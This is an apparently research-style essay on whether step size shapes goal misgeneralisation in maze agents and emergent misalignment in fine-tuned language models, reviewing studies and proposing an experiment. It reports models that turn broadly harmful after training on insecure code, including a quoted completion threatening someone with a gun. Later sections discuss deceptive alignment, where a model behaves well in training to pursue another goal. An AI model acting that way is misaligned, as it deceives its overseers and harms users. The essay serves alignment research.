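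Each combination of goals had only one agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that the random seed can change the outcome considerably. The averages over many combinations are therefore more reliable than any single example.

#### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simplified model of training that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. If φ is a list that marks which features an object has, the object's value to the agent is

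v = φ·Sw

The matrix S determines how strongly each feature affects behaviour and how training on one feature affects the value of another. With only the goal in the maze, the model's probability that the agent reaches it is p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). At each stage of training, w follows the gradient that increases

J = p + τh(p)

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy, which is highest when p is one half. The constant τ therefore stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Working out the gradient gives

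∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

Training stops changing w when the goal's value, v, equals 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is about 0.70, so v ends at 1.43 and the simulated agent reaches the goal 81% of the time.

The direction Sᵀφ never changes during a stage, so w moves along a straight line until the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The value of any other object, with features φ′, changes by

(1/τ − v₀) × (φ′·SSᵀφ)/(φ·SSᵀφ)

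where v₀ is the goal's value at the start of the stage. The bracket on the left is the shortfall that training has to make up. The fraction determines how much of it carries over to the other object.

A simplified calculation shows why early goals persist. The diagonal entries of SSᵀ measure the strength of each feature, and the fitted values are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross. If we ignore the effects of one feature on another and start every value at zero, four training sequences give:

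| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

After training on the red diamond, red is already worth 0.81. When the red cross becomes the goal, training has to add only 0.63, which it divides between red and cross. This second stage doesn't change the value of diamond. Given a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, this simulated agent would slightly favour the diamond, even though it trained on the cross most recently.

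The full model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its prediction error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so earlier goals matter. But a version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of only 0.153, so order explains little of the overall variation, even if it matters for particular pairs of goals. Brown and Young concede that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

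A harder test was to fit the model only to agents with one goal and then predict the behaviour of agents with two. The error rose to 0.185, still lower than for any of the alternatives tested.

Brown and Young describe the diagonal entries of SSᵀ as "feature-specific learning rates". These are strengths inferred from the agents' behaviour after training, not step sizes in the sense of η. The optimiser's learning rate was 0.0001 for every agent, but these strengths differ between features. A cross, for example, has a higher value than black because the network generalises more readily from crosses.

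The model also cannot show an effect of step size in mazes with a single object. In those mazes, w moves along a fixed line and stops at a fixed value, so it reaches the same end point at every step size for which it converges. The same was true of the earlier two-parameter model that added its weights. Real networks also multiply weights together, which the latent model leaves out.

### Step size in these experiments

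The largest experiments changed several possible causes directly, but they either kept the learning rate fixed or did not include it in their main comparisons:

| Experiments | What the researchers changed | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Share of levels with a displaced coin; size of the region containing the cheese | 0.0005, the only value listed |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Share of distinguishing levels; training objective; method of estimating regret | Not a variable in the main comparisons |
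| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Random seed; colours of objects and backgrounds | No value listed; only the seed differed within each group |
| Brown and Young | Goals, distracting objects and the order of training | 0.0001 for every agent |

The training data, the objective and the random seed can each change which goal an agent learns, and so can the order of training when goals share a feature. The seed results are less specific because the initial weights and the training levels changed together, so their effects can't be separated. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of discrete steps, and we have no firm theoretical prediction either, because there is no modified equation for policy gradients.

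Large steps helped classifiers most clearly when between 2.5% and 10% of training examples contradicted the easy cue. In the corner world, ordinary training still failed when 1% of levels were distinguishing. A reasonable experiment would test whether larger steps lower the share of distinguishing levels that an agent needs to learn the intended goal.

The proposed explanation for classifiers relies on confident mistakes producing large gradients, which may not happen in reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent makes a single choice in a distinguishing level and picks the rewarded option, worth a reward of 1, with probability p. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the gradient on the right answer's logit has size 1 − p. With policy gradients, the average size is p(1 − p), because the agent is rewarded only when it picks that option. At p = 0.01, these are 0.99 and 0.0099, a hundredfold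 difference. Real agents make many choices per level, and PPO adjusts its gradients in ways this calculation omits. Still, a level where the agent almost never reaches the cheese may have little influence on training, and larger steps would not by themselves provide information about where the cheese is.

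## Does the learning rate change how a fine-tuned language model misgeneralises?

Lowering the learning rate can make a fine-tuned language model misgeneralise less, but in the clearest example the lower rate probably also meant less training. The one experiment that varied the learning-rate schedule to look for better-behaved solutions found none.

Both results concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a language model behave harmfully on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security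 course. The original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

Emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralisation because more than one rule fits the training data. A model that only writes insecure code and a model that is harmful in general could both reproduce the training examples, so only their answers to other questions can distinguish them. But in goal misgeneralisation the training reward is correct, whereas in emergent misalignment the training examples are themselves harmful. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already behaves well, so an explanation has to cover why it loses that behaviour. Most tests score single answers, which are weaker evidence of a goal than an agent's skilled navigation to the wrong object.

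### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, so that the model uses

W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank, the number of rows in A and columns in B, and α is a fixed scale. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, LoRA with rank 32 trains 327,680 numbers instead of 26.2 million.

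Like the model f(x) = abx, LoRA multiplies trained weights, in its case the matrices A and B, so the step size could affect where training ends. The stability limit applies only to curvature with respect to A and B, since the other weights are frozen.

### Smaller steps or less training?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They fine-tuned the same models on secure code as a control. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. When given the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model wrote about ending the friendship after fine-tuning on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun after fine-tuning on insecure code.

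Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure version. GPT-4o met this criterion. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met it with both random seeds, and three more met it with one seed.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

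Schreiber and Goldstein tested only one reduced rate and do not list the number of steps they used with it. They say they chose the rate to slow training enough to avoid a late phase in which misalignment appears. If the number of steps stayed the same, the run covered 3% of the original training time, and matching that time would have taken 33 times as many steps.

The open models show what less training does by itself. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each one at regular intervals and looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure and secure versions did not differ significantly. The table lists every run that became misaligned:

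| Last safe step, out of 40 | Model | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 93.3% |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 100% |
| 12 | Qwen3-235B, second seed | 75.1% |
| 24 | Qwen3-235B, first seed | 96.6% |
| 28 | Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 87.2% |
| 32 | Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 100% |
| 36 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe step. Stopping early does not change the size of the steps already taken, yet the models still learned most of the task with much less misalignment, as in the GPT-4o run. Less training is therefore enough to explain the GPT-4o result, although smaller steps may have contributed.

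Early stopping has limits. A checkpoint counts as safe if the test finds no significant difference, but the test could miss a small one. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the models on reckless medical advice instead, misalignment appeared after an average of 39% of the improvement in training loss, and no model had a safe checkpoint with 90% of that improvement. Early stopping may also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Under hostile instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and well above the secure version's 21–27%.

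A fairer test of step size would keep training time equal. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which studies a way of preventing emergent misalignment, contains an example of how to do this. Its one-epoch runs used a learning rate that fell linearly from 0.000075 to zero, while its longer runs used a constant rate of half that starting value. The falling rate also averages half its starting value, so the step sizes in the first epoch add up to about the same total under both schedules. Misalignment eventually returned as training continued, even with the preventive method in place. The paper does not compare the two schedules, so it adds evidence about training time but not about step size.

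#### How damage grows with training time

Theory also suggests that training time can matter far more than step size. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can weaken a model's safety behaviour. They assume that this behaviour depends on a few directions in parameter space, and that the fine-tuning gradient initially has almost no component along them. As the parameters move, the gradient changes and starts to push them along those directions.

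In the simplest case, the path accelerates into one such direction at a rate γ. After a training time t it has moved ½γt² that way. If the alignment loss has curvature λ in that direction, it rises by

½λ(½γt²)² = ⅛λγ²t⁴

Doubling the training time therefore causes 16 times as much damage. Springer and colleagues prove the fourth-power growth for gradient flow, so in their theory the damage does not depend on finite steps.

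Finite steps would even reduce it slightly. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later step moves the parameters by η²γ, so after a training time t = nη the displacement is

½γt²(1 − 1/n)

With 43 steps, the number in Schreiber and Goldstein's open-model runs, this is 2.3% less than under gradient flow, and the damage is about 4.6% less. Halving the training time would reduce the damage by 94%.

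This calculation applies to plain gradient descent early in training. Springer and colleagues also assume that the original model is already optimal for alignment. With harmful training data, the gradient may point towards misalignment from the start, and the damage would then grow more slowly than the fourth power of time.

### Testing different schedules

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps. They were looking for solutions that fit this harmful data equally well but behave better elsewhere. In some runs the learning rate decayed towards zero along a cosine curve, with or without restarts at a high value. In others it rose and fell in repeated cycles. They also varied the length of the warm-up and used learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003.

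To compare the runs, they defined Max Score Difference as the largest difference in alignment score between any two runs where the one with the lower training loss also has the better alignment score. Suppose run A ends with a loss of 0.8 and a score of 45, while run B ends with a loss of 0.9 and a score of 40. Run A fits the harmful advice better but is also better aligned, so the difference for this pair is five points. A large Max Score Difference could mean that the two schedules reached different kinds of solution.

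The differences shrank as Zhang and colleagues tested more questions. Language models scored every answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for harmlessness:

| Question set | Number of questions | Max Score Difference, alignment | Max Score Difference, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Harmfulness | 100 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Harmfulness | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
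| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| General user questions | 100 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The largest of many noisy differences is positive even if every run is equally well aligned. Noise from the choice of questions shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so going from 24 questions to 320 would reduce it by a factor of about 3.7, but a real gap between two solutions would remain. On the harmfulness questions, the measured differences fell by factors of about 10 and 7, which suggests that any real gap is small.

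Training loss predicted alignment much better than the choice of schedule did. On the 320 harmfulness questions, the correlation between training loss and the alignment score was 0.84, so models that fitted the harmful advice better were generally worse aligned. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the schedules may have led to the same minimum, or to different minima that all cause emergent misalignment.

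This is evidence against an easy remedy, but only weak evidence against a finite-step bias. The two learning rates differ by a factor of three, and some classifiers in earlier experiments needed a much larger change to show a clear effect. No run approximated gradient flow. Zhang and colleagues left measuring sharpness for future work, so we don't know whether any run came near its stability limit. If none did, changing the schedule would not have changed which minima were stable.

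Max Score Difference also misses cases where larger steps slightly lower the loss and make alignment much worse. Since a lower loss normally goes with worse alignment, such a pair would not count, even if alignment changed far more than the change in loss could explain.

Using only LoRA may also have hidden differences between learning-rate schedules. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found that full fine-tuning of Adam-pretrained models worked worse with Muon, a newer optimiser, than with Adam, but LoRA narrowed the gap. They argue that LoRA helps by limiting how strongly training changes the model. If so, it might also make different schedules produce more similar models, and a result from LoRA alone may not hold for full fine-tuning.

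### Is the broad solution more stable?

Training on a narrow harmful task often makes a model broadly harmful, even though the model could learn the narrow task alone. Soligo and colleagues' *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) offers an explanation. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, it uses measures of efficiency and stability to show that the broad solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one. An efficient solution lowers the training loss substantially with a small change to the weights, and a stable solution keeps the loss low when the weights are perturbed.

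Finite steps could produce a preference for stable solutions, because large steps rule out minima that are too sharp. If the narrow solution were sharper than the broad one, increasing the step size would rule it out first. However, stability under random perturbations depends on the average curvature over all directions, while the limit of 2/η applies to the direction of greatest curvature. With Adam, the small-step correction usually favours steep slopes, so it would not explain a preference for flat solutions.

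Other biases can favour the broad solution without any help from step size. Suppose that a model can produce the harmful training answers by changing a broad weight g, a narrow weight n, or both, and that its loss is

L = ½(2g + n − 1)²

The broad solution is more efficient because changing only the broad weight requires g = 0.5, while changing only the narrow weight requires n = 1. Starting from zero, gradient flow ends at g = 0.4 and n = 0.2, where the broad weight supplies 80% of the output. Gradient descent ends at the same point for every step size at which it converges.

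Every solution in this example has a sharpness of 5, so flatness does not distinguish them. The broad solution can still appear more stable. If we perturb each solution in proportion to the size of its weights, the loss rises four times as much at the narrow solution, because its weight is twice as large. A measured preference for efficient and stable solutions could therefore arise with or without a finite-step bias.

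There is also evidence that the pull towards broad misalignment exists before step size can have any effect. Nadaf calculated the direction of the first Adam step when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then measured how much a small move in that direction would favour misaligned answers over aligned ones. Insecure code favoured misaligned answers about 7% more than the same code presented as educational. These measurements also predicted how the model's preferences changed on individual groups of questions over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The first step has the same direction whatever its size, so step size cannot explain the initial pull.

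This measure is only loosely related to how the models behave after fine-tuning. An ordinary chat dataset produced a stronger pull than insecure code did. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on educational code, the reverse of the expected order.

Nadaf also measured curvature along eight directions in which earlier misaligned fine-tunes had moved. Their total curvature was about seven times that of a random set of directions, and none was flat. Large steps might therefore discourage movement in these directions, but the measurement does not establish this, because it describes the model before fine-tuning, while the stability limit depends on the fine-tuning loss. It also compares misaligned directions with random ones, not with those of a narrow solution.

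Even a consistent preference for flatness would not guarantee better behaviour. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) gives a linear example in which the loss is 2.5 times more curved along the reliable feature than along the misleading one, so choosing the flatter direction means relying on the misleading feature.

### Larger steps and forgetting

The best-controlled comparisons of learning rates in language models concern forgetting. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on assistant conversations. They used a constant learning rate after a warm-up and tracked performance on six tests of general ability. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher learning rates had lost more of their general ability, and their internal representations had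 moved further from the original models'.

Comparing models at equal loss rules out the simplest explanation, that the models trained at a low learning rate forgot less because they had learned less of the new task. The models still differ in minibatch noise, and they may have trained for different lengths of time.

To find out why larger steps caused more forgetting, Rofin and colleagues examined the first 100 steps. As they lengthened a step, each added unit of length reduced the loss by less, while the change in the representations kept growing in proportion to the length. A longer step therefore reduced the loss less for the same amount of change in the representations. This compares single steps from the same point, so it does not prove that a whole run with larger steps must end farther from its starting point. On the one-parameter quadratic, for example, every run with ηλ below 1 stays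 on the same side of the minimum and has the same θ at any given loss.

Another reason comes from diagonal linear networks, a simplified model in which Even and colleagues proved that larger steps act like a smaller initialisation. This reduces the influence of the starting point, which can be useful when training starts from random weights, but in fine-tuning the starting weights contain what the model has already learned. When Rofin and colleagues trained such a network from pretrained weights using minibatches, large steps removed many of the features that pretraining had used but the new task did not need.

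The same bias could therefore help a classifier trained from scratch and harm a fine-tuned language model. If the bias also erased what a model had learned from safety training, larger steps would make misalignment more likely. That is a conjecture, since Rofin and colleagues measured general ability, not alignment.

Larger steps may still help during pretraining. Rofin and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate late in pretraining makes the model sharper, which increases forgetting during fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that larger pretraining rates and a shorter final decay let models learn a new task with less forgetting. An explicit method for finding flat minima had a similar benefit.

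Other experiments confirm that learning rates matter in practice, but they don't isolate the effect of step size. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a language model to use software tools, making two passes through the data. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities. Smaller batches also meant more steps over the same two passes, so the two runs differed in learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The main set of earlier abilities includes resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful requests, but an average over many abilities doesn't show how safety changed.

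The choice of learning rate can also distort comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Earlier work concluded that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced this result when it compared the two methods only at the rates best for learning. When it also considered other rates, full fine-tuning of GPT-2 generally achieved a better balance between learning and forgetting than LoRA did.

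*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned language models on selected harmless examples and measured harmful behaviour at different learning rates. Harmfulness increased at learning rates above 0.00005 and then levelled off. The paper suggests a lower rate as a simple precaution. But a higher rate also means more training, unless the number of steps is reduced as the rate rises.

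Fragile measurements also make these causes harder to separate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of emergent misalignment changes substantially with the judge scoring the same answers and with the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

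## Would goal misgeneralisation disappear if the steps were infinitely small?

No. When two goals both fit the training data, gradient flow still has to end at one of them, and it can end at the wrong one. Step size could still affect how often that happens, so we need to separate three claims:

| Claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Step size causes goal misgeneralisation | Agents trained with small enough steps pursue the intended goal |
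| Step size influences which of several fitting goals an agent learns | The share of agents pursuing each goal changes with step size, but some agents may misgeneralise at every step size |
| Step size explains the differences between trained agents | Agents trained at the same step size mostly share a goal, and agents trained at different step sizes often don't |

Step size can influence which goal an agent learns and still explain almost none of the variation between agents. Suppose that 50% of agents learn the intended goal with small steps and 60% do with large ones. In an even mixture of the two groups, step size accounts for only 1% of the variance in the goal learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents differed widely when only the random seed changed, so step size can't be the main source of those differences.

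### Why gradient flow has to choose too

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might go to a door or to a red object.

During training, a reward for reaching anything red would have been the same as the reward for reaching a door, so the gradients would have been the same too, at every step size. From the same starting weights and random draws, training produces the same agent whichever goal the designers had in mind. If that agent goes to red objects, it misgeneralises when the designers wanted doors but not when they wanted red objects, and the reverse is true if it goes to doors. Smaller steps may change which agent training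 produces, but no step size gives the right agent in both cases.

So step size can't be the general cause of goal misgeneralisation. The condition that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved doesn't depend on step size either, because it concerns only how well a policy with the substitute goal scores on the training levels.

Sometimes the training data contain a hint about the intended goal, but training doesn't use it. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the designers reward the agent when the lamp is on. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But an agent that values pressing the button and one that values light both press the button as often as they can. Training selects agents by what they do, so it can't separate these two.

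### Would gradient flow choose the intended goal?

Finite steps introduce errors that take gradient descent off the steepest path down the training loss. Following that path more exactly doesn't add any information about what the designers intended, because the training loss is the same for both goals. This is an objection to the view that misgeneralisation is a side effect of those errors. On that view, designers don't choose their goals at random, and gradient flow might reliably find the kind they tend to want.

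A linear classifier gives a simple counterexample. Suppose every training example has a strong cue of size 2 and a weak cue of size 0.5, both with the same sign as the correct answer. *GD's Implicit Bias on Separable Data* explains why gradient descent on a linear model learns the boundary with the largest margin, or greatest distance to the nearest training example. Here, that boundary weights the cues in the ratio 2 to 0.5. On a new input where the weak cue's sign is reversed, the score is proportional to 2 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.75, compared with 4.25 in training. The classifier still follows the strong cue, with 88% of its usual score, and so gives the wrong answer if the designers intended it to follow the weak cue.

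If the weights start at zero, this happens at every step size. Each gradient is a multiple of (2, 0.5), so the weights have the right ratio after the first step and keep it from then on.

There are also proofs for networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks in a setting where some network can withstand input changes of size around √d, where d is the input dimension. But gradient flow converges to a network whose answers flip under much smaller changes. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) shows that this can happen even when the network has far more parameters than it needs. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves a similar result for ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, so in this setting neither gradient flow nor discrete steps reach the robust solution.

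These theorems concern small, deliberately chosen changes to the input rather than goals, but they refute the general idea that gradient flow finds the better function whenever one exists. The little evidence about cues also counts against that idea. In both the two-cue example and Rosenfeld and Risteski's image network, smaller steps left the model with a stronger response to the easier cue.

### How step size could still influence the goal

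The argument that step size influences which goal a model learns has three links:

1. A different step size changes the path of training or the minima it can settle in.
2. The new minimum computes a different function.
3. The new function serves a different goal when the goals come apart.

The first link is well supported. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) tests it with unusually good controls, training networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and using the same initial weights for every step size. Each run stopped at the same training loss. The results changed at a critical step size of

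η_c = 2/s

where s is the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches on the way to that loss. Below η_c, every run ended with nearly the same sharpness and the same total size of weights as gradient flow. Above it, the final sharpness fell roughly as 2/η and the weights grew. The pattern also appeared in convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer.

The same runs support the second link. In some settings, the test loss fell and then rose as the step size increased. Networks with different test losses must compute different functions, and minibatch noise can't be the reason for the difference here. In other settings, such as CIFAR-10 with squared-error loss, the test loss didn't follow this pattern. The runs also had the same training loss but different training times, so the differences in test loss may not come from discretisation alone.

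The third link is the weakest. The closest evidence comes from classifiers, most of them trained with minibatches. No published experiment appears to compare the goals of agents trained at different step sizes with everything else held fixed. The learned function might become smoother between training examples while the agent still runs to the end of the level.

Quintin Pope's review of 16 papers on inductive biases identifies the same gap. Pope treats finite steps as a source of bias towards flat regions, citing Barrett and Dherin, but the mathematics describes properties such as flatness or how rapidly a function varies. He remarks that functions are easy to rank by how rapidly they vary, and much harder to rank by how much they would incline a network to like geese. He considers working out what measurable biases imply for behaviour such as deception to be the bottleneck.

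Flatness alone doesn't determine whether a model will behave as intended in a new situation. One explanation in Pope's review of why flat minima generalise assumes that the training loss and the test loss have minima a short distance apart. If that distance is δᵢ along each direction and the curvature is λᵢ, training to the first minimum leaves the test loss about ½Σλᵢδᵢ² above its own minimum, which is a small gap where the loss is flat. A reader objected that this doesn't explain why the two minima should be close. There is little reason to expect them to be close in goal misgeneralisation, since the new situation rewards different behaviour.

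More data wouldn't necessarily make such biases unimportant. *Inductive biases stick around* argues that once a model is large enough to fit all its training data, further gains come from an implicit preference for some of the solutions that fit the data over others. That is a reason to study this preference in large models, but it doesn't show how much of it comes from step size.

### Other explanations

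Alignment researchers have mostly explained the choice between goals without mentioning step size. Several of their explanations would apply equally under gradient flow.

#### Simplicity

Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several unintended goals will be simpler than the intended one, because there are many more of them. Some researchers also argue that the weights that implement a simple goal fill more of parameter space, because a simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters. For example, in a cube with sides of length 1, fixing one parameter leaves a plane and fixing two leaves a line. About 2% of the cube lies within 0.01 of the plane and 0.03% lies within 0.01 of the line, so a random point is roughly 64 times as likely to be near the plane as the line.

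This advantage exists before the first training step. It is somewhat related to flatness, because the loss doesn't change along the directions that a goal leaves free. But the stability limit depends only on the sharpest direction, and a goal that leaves millions of directions free can still have one that is too sharp to be stable. Gradient descent also doesn't draw weights at random, so volume alone doesn't determine where it ends.

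Gradient flow has its own bias towards simple solutions. A paper co-written by Nicolas Flammarion analyses networks with one hidden ReLU layer that start from small weights. Early in training, the neurons line up with a few key directions, which gives the network a sparse representation. Whether such a bias helps a model learn the intended goal depends on whether that goal is simpler than the alternatives.

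#### The order of learning

Mark Xu's post *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* considers deceptive models, which behave well in training only so that they can pursue another goal later. Xu first argues that a randomly chosen model that scores perfectly in training is likely to be deceptive, because few goals match the training objective, but many others would give a capable model a reason to act as if it had that objective.

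Xu then describes training as a race. Once a model's goal agrees with the intended one in 99% of cases, correcting it further brings 99% less benefit, while learning more about the world continues to help. In an invented numerical example, the model can deceive successfully by step 125, well before training has finished correcting its goal.

Xu assumes that each update makes the model "maximally infinitesimally better" at the training objective, which describes gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. If we halved the step size, the model in the example would become able to deceive at about step 250 instead of step 125, but its goal would also be corrected half as fast, so the order wouldn't change. Xu's claim that deception has a "broad basin" means that training keeps improving a model that has begun to deceive, not that the loss is flat there.

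One reader challenged the starting point of the race, replying that a model begins with no goal, so varied training examples could prevent it from settling on a bad one before it understands enough to deceive. Others thought the outcome depends on whether the model first learns to understand the training objective, to plan for the long term or to recognise that it is in training. Xu also concedes that a bias towards simplicity might slightly favour models that point to the intended objective over deceptive ones.

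#### Early proxies that crowd out later goals

Hubinger and colleagues argue that any local search will tend to start by building the parts of a model that have the fewest dependencies. An agent pursuing a proxy has to work out how its actions affect the proxy, but to pursue the intended goal through that proxy, it also has to work out how the two are related. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect agents to become competent at pursuing proxies first, and perhaps to move closer to the intended goal later.

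The agent may never switch from the proxy to the intended goal, because an agent that already earns nearly all the reward has little gradient left to learn from. At Xu's figure of 99% of the reward, the gradient is about a hundredth of its original strength, so the switch takes roughly a hundred times as much training time. Smaller steps don't shorten that time. If the proxy works in every training level, the gradient is zero and the agent never switches.

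Brown and Young link this effect, known as gradient starvation, to the persistence of early goals in their agents. Pope describes a network, trained with supervised learning, that learned a simple feature that was right for most of the data and memorised the exceptions, although a slightly more complex feature would have classified everything correctly. He reports that the network hadn't switched to the better feature after 2.5 million steps.

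Step size could still matter under this explanation. In Li and colleagues' image experiment, large steps delayed the learning of an easy patch, though added noise did the same. If large steps can keep a model from relying on a proxy early in training, they could change which goal it learns by changing the order in which it learns.

#### The architecture

Some preferences come from the network's design. Brown and Young found that their agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, and attribute this to the convolutional network they used. Pope discusses using the neural tangent kernel to calculate which functions an architecture learns most easily. The kernel changes during training to suit the data, so a trained network's preferences come partly from its design and partly from what it has learned. The step size may affect how the kernel changes, but at the start of training the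 preferences are the same for every step size.

#### Crossing a barrier

One argument in the alignment debate does depend on small steps. If a clumsy deceiver scores worse than an honest model, a training process that moves continuously and only improves would never pass through clumsy deception to reach skilled deception. The argument is strongest for gradient flow, where the loss never rises. Finite steps can raise the loss, as in a catapult, so they could in principle carry a model across this barrier of higher loss, and smaller steps would then be safer. However, nobody appears to have observed such a crossing, and real models may have a route to skilled deception along which the loss never rises.

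### An experiment that could decide

A good test would start by training agents to copy an expert's moves in a fixed set of small mazes. The expert would always go to an object that satisfies both goals, such as a red door. Imitation uses an ordinary supervised loss, so researchers could compute full-batch gradients and use both the modified loss and central flow. The agent would still have to navigate new mazes by itself, so its behaviour would be better evidence of a goal than a classifier's labels are. A second stage could use PPO.

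The experiment needs two training sets, one where the goals require the same behaviour in every maze and one where they require different behaviour in about 1% of mazes. Ordinary training still failed at that percentage in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner world. The mechanisms that helped classifiers relied on conflicting examples, so step size may matter only in the second set.

For each set of initial weights, the researchers would train:

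- a run with very small steps, to approximate gradient flow and measure η_c;
- runs at, say, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times η_c, all for the same training time;
- small-step runs with the penalty (η/4)‖∇L‖² added, where η is the step size of the run they are meant to imitate;
- runs that follow central flow with its limit set to 2/η, for the step sizes above η_c.

The runs with small steps take up most of the computing time. If the reference run uses a step size of 0.1 times η_c, it needs 40 times as many steps as the fastest run, which uses 4 times η_c. If the fastest run took 40 minutes, one set of ordinary runs would take about 37 hours and 100 sets would take about 3,700 hours, excluding the penalty and central flow runs.

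Using the same initial weights at every step size makes an effect easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 100 matched pairs, 15 agents switch to the intended goal when the steps get larger and five switch away from it. The net change of ten is about 2.2 times the difference that chance would typically produce. With two unrelated groups of 100 agents, a difference of ten points would be only about 1.4 times the typical chance difference. Researchers should also repeat some large-step runs with a tiny change to the initial weights, because training at the edge of stability may be so sensitive to them that agents switch goals for no systematic reason.

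The researchers could measure goals with Brown and Young's two-object mazes, which have one object for each goal. That method also counts episodes in which the agent reaches neither object within 200 moves, which separates a changed goal from lost ability. Some test mazes may be impossible to solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues dealt with this by treating the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the highest to expect. Differences in training loss could also affect the result, so the researchers should compare agents at equal loss as well as at equal training time.

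| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Agents misgeneralise only when the steps are large | Step size causes misgeneralisation in this task |
| The share pursuing each goal is the same at every step size | Data, initial weights or architecture decide, and step size has little influence |
| The share changes gradually from the smallest steps upwards, and the added penalty reproduces the change | Step size influences the goal through the small-step correction |
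| The share changes only above η_c, and central flow reproduces the change | Step size influences the goal through the stability limit |
| The share changes only above η_c, but central flow doesn't reproduce the change | Spikes and oscillations, which central flow averages out, influence the goal |
| Many agents switch goals, but equally often in each direction, and more often than after a minute change to the weights | Step size explains some differences between agents without favouring either goal |
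| The share changes with minibatches but not with full batches | The effect requires minibatch noise |

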